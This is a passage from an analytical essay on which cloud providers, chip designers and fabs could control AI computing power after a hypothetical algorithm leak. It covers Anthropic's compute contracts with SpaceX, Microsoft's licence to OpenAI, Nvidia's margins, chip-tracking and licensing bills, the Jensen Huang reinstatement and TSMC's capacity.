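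From early 2027, either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their computing agreements on 90 days' notice. The agreements otherwise run through 2029 and could bring SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the capacity. When the first agreement was new, Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back", as quoted in CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. Anthropic might not have replacements ready. It has arranged a further $213.8 billion of capacity that depends on its suppliers' financing, buildings or approvals, or is subject to termination rights, and it expects only about $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027, according to the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*.

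SpaceX would lose revenue if it took back the machines it rents out. It makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, and Musk has pushed aside in-house projects such as Grok Imagine, an image generator. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. SpaceX and Anthropic depend on each other, and for now the rent is worth more to SpaceX than the control it gives up.

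A leak of the scenario's algorithm could quickly reverse that judgement, since the same chips could do far more for their owner. Once the fixed periods ended, SpaceX could recover its data centres about three months after the leak, well before the one-year date. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have to wait years, or break their contracts and pay damages. A court might award Anthropic tens of billions of dollars, but that may be small next to the profits from directing that much AI. The owners are more likely to be deterred by the prospect of every other tenant looking for another landlord. By the ten-year date nearly all of today's contracts will have expired, and the owners will be able to decide again.

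Amazon has also invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Google about $23 billion, but their shares give them little say in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary votes, held by "primarily strategic business partners", which presumably include both companies. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company has the general authority to elect a majority of the board. A cloud company that wanted Claude to serve its own ends would have more influence through its control of the computers Claude runs on than through its shares.

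### Microsoft and the AGI clause

Microsoft has a long licence to the technology of OpenAI, a leading lab that it hosts. Neither Amazon nor Google is known to have a similar licence from a leading lab it hosts. For years, however, Microsoft's licence did not cover the kind of breakthrough considered here. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI offered to license only its "pre-AGI" technologies. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI built such a system, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights.

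OpenAI and Microsoft had to agree on how to recognise AGI, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces their attempts. A 2023 agreement that leaked to the press defined AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's early investors, about $100 billion. From October 2025, an independent expert panel would check any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI.

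On 27 April 2026 the companies dropped the idea. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep its licence, now non-exclusive, to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with it through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms. Willison takes the quoted words to mean that the AGI clause is gone, as does The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Those words apply only to the payments, but the licence has a fixed end date and no mention of AGI, which supports the same reading.

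The October 2025 agreement dealt separately with research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models. It gave Microsoft rights to that research only until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The April announcement doesn't mention research. If OpenAI invented the algorithm in the LessWrong post, Microsoft could apparently use the resulting model but might have no right to the method. However, a system that learns as it runs contains its learning method, so Microsoft could hardly run the product without having the method too.

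Microsoft could therefore control many copies of OpenAI's breakthrough without breaking any promise. It already has the chips to run them, and it would choose their standing instructions and tasks. This advantage would be large after one year but would disappear before the tenth year unless the companies renewed the licence.

Microsoft and OpenAI have both been trying to depend less on each other. OpenAI can now sell its products on any cloud. It planned to use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's own AI chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft complained about the deal but didn't sue (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft is developing its own frontier models (Sweezy, 2026), but Corden (2026), citing an analysis of Microsoft's filings, reports that around 70% of its AI business still depends entirely on OpenAI.

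### Whether access to users is a bottleneck

*could fabs own ai* largely dismisses the platform companies' hold on "eyeballs and wallets". It argues that people and companies look out for useful new things, so they will find a good AI wherever it is.

ChatGPT is the best evidence for this. OpenAI has no operating system, search engine or social network of any size, yet Epoch AI puts its users at around one billion. Google and Microsoft had far better access to the same people but lost the first few years of the contest. OpenAI did need some cooperation from Apple and Google, since many people use ChatGPT through an app that one of them lets users install. Neither has tried to remove it, perhaps because customers would be furious and competition authorities would act.

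Meta did try something similar on WhatsApp. In October 2025 it changed its rules for businesses so that, from 15 January 2026, companies whose main product was a general AI assistant could no longer offer it there. Meta's own assistant stayed, and a shop could still use AI to answer questions about its orders.

Authorities responded within weeks, which is fast for competition law. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case that month, and in February it told Meta it intended to order temporary access for rivals. In March, Meta offered to let rival assistants back in for a year in Europe if they paid a fee. The offer shifted the dispute from whether rivals could enter to how much they should pay, and a high enough fee can exclude a small company as effectively as a ban.

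The rule hurt start-ups more than OpenAI. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, but it had over 800 million weekly users in total and could direct people to its own app. Start-ups such as Luzia, an assistant that had built its user base on WhatsApp, stood to lose their main route to the public. A messaging app may therefore be able to keep a new assistant from becoming widely used, even if it can't do the same to an established one.

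The bottleneck looks stronger among business customers than the post suggests. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic made 48% of its revenue through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A bank that already has an Amazon account, with security checks and a budget in place, can add Claude to its bill without negotiating a new contract. The cloud companies keep a fee, and Anthropic's payments to such partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and could favour their own models. But these customers chose Claude over whatever the cloud companies would have preferred to sell them, so the cloud companies have done more to collect fees than to decide which models customers use.

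The post's claim seems truest when one product is plainly better than the rest. People went out of their way to get ChatGPT because nothing on their phones was like it. When products are close substitutes, most people use whatever is already there. That is why Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, even though anyone can change the setting in a few seconds.

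After a leak, the products would at first be close substitutes, because everyone would have the same nearly optimal design. A platform company could put its version on a billion devices in a single software update, and each copy would learn from the people who used it. A small early advantage from being the default could therefore grow into a difference in quality. So access to users might matter more in this scenario than it has so far, at least in the first year. But that access would give a company control only if it offered its own AI, since Apple, for example, could collect a fee from every assistant on the iPhone without directing any of them.

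### Google as lab, landlord and chip designer

Google has nearly everything that the other companies in this section must rent or negotiate for. It owns a leading lab, the largest stock of AI chips, a cloud business, the Android operating system, the Chrome browser and the dominant search engine. About three quarters of its computing power comes from chips it designed. If the method leaked, Google could write its own version, run it on its own machines and offer it to its own users without another company's permission.

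Google still couldn't control most of the world's AI alone. Its quarter of the 15 million H100 equivalents is about 3.75 million, more than twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Every other company has less, so Google would need at least two partners to reach a majority. A pact between the largest cloud companies to keep their chips for themselves would blatantly violate competition law. Google has also promised part of its capacity to customers such as Anthropic.

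The post gives Google no higher a score for purpose than a fab, on the grounds that "Google can't decide on anything to do they like". The joke has some basis. Google is notorious for launching products and abandoning them, and for years it ran two separate AI groups, which it merged only in 2023, after ChatGPT had overtaken both. But these are the problems of a company with too many projects. A fab with a million spare AI chips might have no idea what to do with them, while Google's search, advertising, video, cloud and research teams would all ask for them immediately.

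The way Google divides its chips supports this reading. DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly two fifths of Google's total, although the plausible range is about 1 million to 2.5 million. Other products and outside customers used the rest. Google now rents computing power from SpaceX, which suggests that it still has ideas for using more, though it may partly be renting to serve its own cloud customers.

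Google's main weakness may be that its businesses have conflicting interests. The cloud division earns money by renting chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's. DeepMind would presumably like those chips, and shareholders benefit from both uses. A leak would force Google's executives to choose quickly between renting out the chips and keeping them to retain control. Because the company is used to doing a bit of everything, they might delay until existing contracts and budgets left little to decide. A determined chief executive could fix this problem faster than a fab could gain direct access to users.

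### Platform companies on the five criteria

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have labs whose researchers would understand a leaked method at once. As hosts, they would also notice from the bills if a customer's need for chips suddenly changed. Oracle and Apple would depend more on others to tell them about a breakthrough.

Platform companies could not redirect all their chips quickly. Few of a cloud company's chips are idle, and to take back those its customers are renting, it must wait for their contracts to end or break them. Building new data centres takes even longer. In the first year after a breakthrough, a platform company would have the most freedom with the chips it already used for its own products, and Google and Meta have many of those.

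Platform companies have plenty of uses for their own chips, as their advertising systems show, but renting the chips out competes with all of them. SpaceX's recent history suggests that an owner will put its own projects aside when a tenant pays enough. As long as that remains true, platform companies will own most of the world's AI chips but let others direct a large part of what runs on them. A platform company that believed in the leaked method would have to turn down rental income for uses whose value its shareholders couldn't yet see.

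No other private candidate can match the platform companies' resources over one year. Their lead is less secure over ten years, because hardware ages quickly and they have to keep buying more to maintain it. Nvidia disclosed that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, a figure that Epoch AI uses to estimate who owns its chips. The big platforms depend on Nvidia, but they are also important customers, which should give them some protection in a chip shortage.

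A lab could replace any one of the five companies, though not easily. Anthropic buys from four of them at once, but says that moving its work elsewhere would be expensive and slow. If all five refused together, the labs would have almost no other source of enough computing power for at least a year or two. Governments could coerce these companies more easily than their size suggests. Data centres can't be hidden or moved, and all five companies have their headquarters in the United States, where a single administration could order them all to keep serving a customer or to cut one off.

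## Chip designers: designs, software and allocation

Even the largest platform companies buy chips from Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips but manufactures none of them. Its data-centre business earned $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, including $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*. The LessWrong post suggests that Nvidia could use this position to gain control because it gets its own hardware at an 80% discount and can refuse to supply others. The discount is real, but it helps Nvidia less than the post implies.

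### Designs, software and the queue

Nvidia's designs are expensive to match. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company has spent more than $10 billion on its modern chip designs, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia relies mainly on the law to protect the designs, since TSMC needs a copy of each one to make the chips.

Nvidia's software is a second barrier. Since 2007 the company has offered CUDA, a set of tools for writing programs that run on its chips. Researchers have built years of work on CUDA, and moving a program to another company's chip can mean rewriting the parts that matter most for speed. This barrier might not last in this scenario, because a very general AI should be good at rewriting software, and a rival designer would need the leaked algorithm rewritten only once.

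Nvidia also decides which customers get chips first when there are too few for everyone willing to pay its price. In November its finance chief, Colette Kress, described "demand far exceeding supply", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. During the 2023 shortage, Nvidia supplied many H100 chips to CoreWeave, then a small cloud company in which it had invested. CoreWeave grew into a major provider, and Nvidia gained a customer that was not designing competing chips.

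Congress has tried to limit chip designers' control over who gets their chips. The Gain AI Act would have let American companies buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia led a lobbying effort that got the measure removed from the 2025 defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop it.

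Nvidia uses its profits to buy shares in its customers and suppliers. It has stakes in the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius and the suppliers Marvell and Corning, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO amid pressure from Trump, investors*. In November 2025 it also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. These minority stakes don't let Nvidia instruct anybody's AI. An unusual contract with CoreWeave comes closer. Until 2032, Nvidia must pay for any data-centre capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, so if demand collapsed, Nvidia would have the use of a lot of machines.

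In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The Next Web reported that Nvidia promised to leave the site open. If Nvidia broke that promise, it could remove a rival's model or make it hard to find, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, and those people could post the files elsewhere. The site may be more useful to Nvidia as a source of information than as a means of control, because after a leak many people would probably publish their versions of the algorithm there, and Nvidia could see which ones were spreading.

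### What it costs to make a chip

The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which preceded the Vera Rubin chips that the company has just begun to ship. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* divides the cost roughly as follows, with the last row making up the remainder:

| Part of the cost | Estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
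| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% |
| Logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power parts, circuit board, final assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

A B200 has two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. TSMC makes them on wafers, which Epoch AI assumes cost $17,000 each. About 64 dies fit on a wafer, so if 60% of them work, each working die costs around $440.

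Memory costs three times as much as the dies. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of it, at about $15 per gigabyte. TSMC then joins the dies and the memory in a single package, and if that step fails, nobody can recover the parts. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the $3,800 of dies and memory in each package comes to $4,750 per working package. The $950 difference is most of the $1,000 listed for lost parts. That $1,000 is the least certain figure in the table and could be anywhere from $420 to $1,700.

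Reported selling prices for the B200 range from $30,000 to $40,000. Production therefore costs 16–21% of the selling price, so the post's 80% margin is about right for the bare chip. But Nvidia sells most of its chips inside servers and racks, on which its margin is probably lower. Nvidia reports a company-wide gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October and expects 71–72% in the next quarter.

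A buyer with a discount *d* gets 1/(1 − *d*) chips for the price of one. At an 80% discount, a dollar buys five times as many chips, and at Nvidia's actual margin it buys about four times as many. The post puts the fabs' discount at 50–75%, which would let them buy two to four times as many. However, a fab gets this discount only on its own work. In a B200, TSMC's dies and packaging account for about $2,000 of the cost, and TSMC would still have to buy the memory from another company.

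The gain also shrinks when the rest of the data centre is counted. Suppose Nvidia's products make up half the cost of a new data centre, and land, buildings, cooling and power equipment make up the rest. If Nvidia got its own products at an 80% discount, it would pay 60% of what others pay for the whole data centre. It could then build about 1.7 times as much for the same money, compared with five times if its own products were the only cost.

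The post also claims that fabrication and assembly cost a tenth of what labs pay. That was about right for the H100 when it was scarcest. Tom's Hardware cites an analyst's estimate that each one cost about $3,100 to make, while Nvidia's partners were selling them for $30,000 to $40,000. The partners kept part of that price. SemiAnalysis put Nvidia's own margin at over 85%, so Nvidia charged at least 6.7 times what the chip cost. For the B200, the price is about five or six times the production cost, so a tenth is now too low. These production costs exclude chip design and software.

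### A chip kept is a sale forgone

Suppose Nvidia keeps a B200 that it could have sold for $35,000. It has spent $6,400 making the chip and given up $28,600 in profit, so the chip has cost it $35,000, the same as Microsoft would have paid. On this view, Nvidia gets no real discount on its own chips.

Nvidia is short of factory time and memory rather than money, so the discount it gets by making chips at cost instead of buying them matters little. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in a single quarter, enough to produce about 4.4 million B200s at cost, but TSMC could not have made that many extra chips.

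Nvidia could also keep chips more cheaply if it were short of buyers, because an unsold chip costs only $6,400 to keep. At present, demand exceeds supply and Nvidia could probably charge more than it does, so keeping a chip may cost it even more than the list price in lost revenue. This could change quickly. The National's *Nvidia posts strong outlook* (2026) mentions growing concern about how companies will finance new data centres, and a financial crash just before the breakthrough would let Nvidia keep chips cheaply when they would be most useful to it.

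If the breakthrough leaked, every owner of chips could do more with them, so buyers would offer more. Nvidia would gain from keeping chips only if its own use of them were worth more than the highest bid. A company that wanted control for its own sake might keep them anyway and accept the loss.

Nvidia could afford to do this for a while. Running the company and making everything it sold cost roughly $38.3 billion in the October quarter (revenue minus operating profit). Its net profit that quarter was $65.3 billion, which would pay for more than five months of production with no sales at all, though shareholders would object.

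Even then, Nvidia would not have a majority of the world's AI chips after one year. Suppose the total stock doubles in the year after the leak, Nvidia designs 70% of the new chips, and it keeps them all. It would end the year with 35% of the total, because its customers would still have the chips they bought earlier. Over ten years those older chips would wear out or become obsolete, and Nvidia's share could rise towards 70% if the fabs kept working for it and its customers did not find another designer, though they would have strong reason to look for one.

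### Other designers

In July 2025 The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance* put Nvidia's share of the market for the chips needed to build AI systems at more than 90%. Market-share figures can understate the competition, because companies can design chips for their own data centres without selling any.

Google is Nvidia's strongest rival. It has designed its own AI chips for over a decade with help from Broadcom, which turns customers' designs into chips a fab can make. Google also supplies other companies, and in October 2025 it agreed to give Anthropic access to up to a million of its chips. Anthropic also uses Trainium, a chip designed by Amazon. In October 2025, OpenAI signed large agreements to design chips with Broadcom and to buy chips from AMD, the main alternative to Nvidia for general-purpose graphics processors.

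Nvidia's prices encourage its customers to design their own chips. Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs* calculates that a $500 million chip design would pay for itself in 24 days at the scale on which OpenAI runs its models, which implies savings of about $21 million a day. This is probably too optimistic, since a new chip may disappoint and also needs software and factory time. But even if it took ten times as long, the design would pay for itself within a year. The calculation is for chips that run finished models, not for training them. In training, only Google has seriously challenged Nvidia, and an algorithm that learned as it ran would need chips that were good at both.

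President Trump considered breaking up Nvidia to increase competition, but changed his mind after learning that new competitors would take years to catch up (Sims, *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*). This is a fair judgement about a newcomer, but less so about Google, which already has a working chip design. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, the quickest remedy would be for Google, Amazon and AMD to take over the factory time that Nvidia no longer paid for. They could not do this if Nvidia kept ordering chips for its own use.

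### Chips that report their location

A designer could build in ways to influence a chip after selling it. US politicians want this because smugglers have been getting advanced chips into China. Their main proposal, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025 and would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up somewhere forbidden. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a version passed by a House committee in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Commerce could choose between several methods, including inspections. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move anything it wanted to hide before the inspectors came.

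The location check that is hardest to cheat relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can't make the chip seem closer than it is, because the reply can be delayed but not sped up.

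In March 2026 the industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small fraction of Nvidia's output if shipments reach the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units that Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimate.

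The act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chip-making machines. Congress still had to pass the package.

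The Commerce Department had already acted on its own in November, when it began to require licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Nvidia may decide which customers it supplies first, but only among those Washington allows to buy.

### Chips that need a licence to run

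The Chip Security Act would make it possible to locate a smuggled chip but not to switch it off, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each chip would have to check its licence before connecting.

Such a chip might contain a code that recognises genuine licences, each valid for, say, 90 days. If no new licence arrived in that time, the chip would stop working. Whoever issued the licences could then shut down a data centre on the other side of the world by not renewing its licences. Foster has not yet published a text, so it is unclear whether the government, Nvidia or both would issue them.

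Nvidia publicly opposed remote "kill switches" in August 2025. It argued that hackers could exploit a hidden shutdown mechanism to attack hospitals or power grids, and that foreign customers would stop trusting American technology. The first objection is strong if one stolen key can stop every chip. Engineers could reduce the danger by dividing authority among several keyholders, though a licence that more people must renew is also more likely to lapse by accident. The second objection depends on whether customers have an alternative. They might accept a licensed chip if the best unlicensed one were far slower.

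The effect of a licence requirement for new chips would depend on how soon the breakthrough followed the law. The requirement would not cover older chips unless Nvidia could add it through a software update that the owners accepted. If the breakthrough came soon after the law, most chips in use a year later would still run without permission, though after ten years nearly all of them would need it.

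### Whether a designer could direct the AI

Withholding chips, tracking them and letting licences lapse are all ways to deny an operator computing power. A chip's licence check cannot distinguish designing a drug from planning a bombing campaign, because both jobs consist of the same multiplications at the chip level. The licence issuer could threaten to stop the chips unless an operator changed its AI's instructions, but the operator would still write the new instructions and would have to show somehow that it had complied.

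Firmware, the basic software that controls a chip's hardware, is the one way Nvidia might bypass the operator and control models running on chips it has already sold. Nvidia has to approve firmware with a digital signature, and a malicious update could in principle copy a model's weights or alter them as they passed through the chip. Confidential computing is meant to keep a model safe from its host, but it would not help much here, because customers rely on Nvidia's keys to prove that the chip is genuine. No public evidence suggests that Nvidia has done anything like this. Discovery would ruin the company, and careful operators delay updates and keep their most sensitive machines off the internet.

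The honest way for Nvidia to gain control is to run its own AI. It already trains open-weight models, called Nemotron, and rents back some of its own chips from cloud companies for research. It could expand both, but it would then compete openly with the customers who provide its income.

### Jensen Huang's eleven days away

In November 2026 the US government helped decide who would run Nvidia. Jensen Huang co-founded the company in 1993 and had led it for more than three decades. On 8 November he told employees by email that he had been unfaithful to his wife. The press had reported relationships with an Nvidia executive and with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Alice Huang had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed over possible breaches of export controls. US officials suspect Alice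 Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies it, and the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said on 12 November that his department had reached no conclusion. Nvidia and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing.

The board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November and announced it the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. Kress became interim chief executive. On 17 November Huang said he would be honoured to return if the board wanted him. The board's chair, Harvey Jones, replied that the board did not intend to reinstate him. Jones considered Huang's behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, The Straits Times reports. Nvidia had hired a recruitment firm to find a successor. By then the company had lost about $410 billion in market value, though it announced record revenue the same day.

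President Trump first suggested Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, for the job. He then called for Huang's return, most openly on Sunday 22 November. Vice President JD Vance contacted directors to argue for it, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*. That day the board voted unanimously to take Huang back. Nvidia announced the decision on 23 November, and its shares rose 31%, adding nearly $1 trillion to its value.

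People involved disagree about what changed the directors' minds. Trump said that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026). Semafor reported that Trump had dialled into the board meeting, which he would not confirm. Huang later denied that the president had pressured the board (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). The board credits its own conversations with Huang and says that information from senior officials convinced it that his return posed no risk to national security.

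Investors and staff also pressed the board to take Huang back. An open letter supporting him gathered more than 200,000 signatures, including about 10,000 from people whom the organisers identified as Nvidia employees, Observer reports. The fall in the share price probably influenced the board more. The price was $155.39 when the board refused to take Huang back, and the size of the later jump implies that it had fallen to about $125.50 by the last trading day before the vote. Trump himself told CNBC that directors were easy to convince once the price began to drop. The fall and the political campaign happened in the same five days, so the timing doesn't show how much each influenced the board.

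The government had unusual means of persuasion. It was investigating possible chip smuggling, it decides which chips Nvidia may export, and the board had asked it for an assurance about security. According to Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*, Huang testified that federal investigators had questioned nobody at Nvidia, so Representative Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, doubts that officials had done the work to support that assurance. Congress has also scrutinized Trump's ownership of Nvidia shares.

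No report suggests that the White House asked for chips or a particular use of AI in return. But a chief executive who owes his job partly to a president may find it harder to refuse him later. The episode is evidence that a government can influence a chip designer, but weaker evidence that it can run one.

### Chip designers on the five criteria

Nvidia would understand a leaked method quickly, since it has its own researchers and works with nearly every leading lab. It knows less about what happens to chips after it sells them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 1 December that he could not recall how many chips Megaspeed had bought or why Nvidia had stopped supplying it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority chose which answers to publicise, and Huang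 had reasons to be cautious under oath.

Nvidia brings out new hardware quickly. Its Vera Rubin platform earned nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Nvidia could stop shipping chips within a day if it was willing to break its contracts. Starting to run the chips itself would take longer, because it would need buildings and electricity that its customers already have. The fastest way to get these would be to offer a cloud company scarce chips in exchange for part of that company's data centres.

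Nvidia has more uses for AI than a fab does. It could use copies of an AI to design chips, write software and train robots. This work would probably need only a small share of the chips it sells, and the whole company is organised to supply other people's projects. Keeping most of its chips would be a much bigger change for Nvidia than for Google, which already keeps many of its own.

Nvidia's resources are mainly money and orders for future chips. Kress says its supply agreements run to the end of the decade, so for several years a rival with a good design might struggle to get it made. This obstacle to rivals is a better reason to fear Nvidia than the 80% discount, and it would give Nvidia more influence five years after the invention than one year after.

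Customers could not replace Nvidia within a year, but they probably could within ten, and the largest have already started. AMD and Broadcom are weaker candidates for control, with less money and fewer orders at the fabs. All three are American companies that need licences to sell their best chips in much of the world, so the US government can coerce them without seizing anything. They also share a supplier and could not make advanced chips without it.

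## Chip fabs: making what everyone else needs

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all send their best chip designs to the same Taiwanese company, TSMC. The author of the LessWrong post thinks this puts fabs in the best position of all the candidates. The argument has four steps:

- Once everyone knows a nearly optimal learning algorithm, anyone who wants more intelligence needs only more chips and the electricity to run them.
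- Only fabs can make chips.
- Nobody can replace the fabs, and no army or industry has overwhelming leverage over them.
- Fabs could therefore keep their chips, build data centres and make everyone else rent.

The first two steps hold up fairly well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, while the owner of a chip can physically keep others away from it. A leak would spread the method to everyone and leave chips as scarce as before. The third step is only half right. TSMC is extremely hard to replace, but the US government has repeatedly made it turn away customers. The fourth step depends on whether a fab would want to direct AI and what it would have to break to do so.

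### How far ahead TSMC is

The post names Intel, Qualcomm, Samsung and TSMC as fabs that could each compete for control, and its author doubts that any of them could overwhelm two others. Qualcomm doesn't belong on the list, because it designs chips, as Nvidia does, and pays TSMC and Samsung to make them. The other three are far from equal. The market researcher TrendForce put TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking at about 70% in mid-2025, and Samsung's at about 7%. The gap is even wider for AI chips. "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories," the analyst Zavier Wong says of TSMC in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). He must be excluding the chips China makes for itself.

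TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). That is within the 50–75% discount the post gives to fabs. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology with a size in nanometres, using smaller numbers for newer generations. Generations of 7 nanometres and below made up 79% of TSMC's wafer sales that quarter.

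The company is expanding as fast as it can. It plans to spend $60–64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that the company has nearly 25 building projects under way and will build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. According to *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压* (张), it is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once, compared with the usual four or five.

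How long a fab takes depends on who builds it, where, and whether the technology is new. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new generation of technology, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Repeating a known process in Taiwan is much quicker. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, which should be producing in the first half of 2028. Building abroad has been slower. TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022 and expects production there in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than it had planned.

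If the breakthrough came tomorrow, nearly all the chips made over the following year would come from existing fabs. TSMC could make somewhat more, for instance by converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, as it is already doing.

### How soon new chips would outnumber old ones

A fab has no control over chips it has already delivered, most of which are in the data centres of the big platform companies. Its power therefore depends on how quickly new chips outnumber old ones.

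Suppose the world's AI computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year and nobody throws old chips away. After *t* years, the total is *g^t* times what it was on the day of the breakthrough, so chips from before the breakthrough make up 1/*g^t* of it and chips made since make up the remaining 1 − 1/*g^t*.

| Growth factor per year (*g*) | New chips' share after one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
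| 1.3 | 23% | 93% |
| 2 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 2.5 | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 2.6 | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 67% | over 99.9% |

Total installed computing power is probably growing about 2.6 times a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the total roughly tripled in 2025 and forecasts growth of two to three times in 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave growth of 2.6 times a year for "compute capacity", but it doesn't specify whether this covers everything installed. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, older chips will soon make up little of the total, and the total will grow at about the same rate as sales.

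In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is about an eighth of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming chips take a quarter to go into service.

Growth of 2.6 times a year can't last a decade, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching 1% of the world's output. But slower growth would barely change the ten-year result. Even if growth averaged only 1.3 times a year, chips made after the breakthrough would make up 93% of the total. Old chips would also be disappearing. Marciniak contrasts AI processors, which lose their value quickly, with the optical fibre laid in the 1990s, which later became part of the internet's infrastructure. If every chip from before the breakthrough had been scrapped by the tenth year, the new share would be 100% at any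 rate of growth.

The one-year result is much less secure because chips take time to ship and install. Epoch AI considers delays of one or two quarters between sale and use. With *g* at 2.6, a three-month delay cuts the new chips' share of what is running from 62% to 51%, and a six-month delay cuts it to 38%. Retiring old chips raises the share, but only slightly in a single year, from 62% to 64% if owners scrapped a tenth of them.

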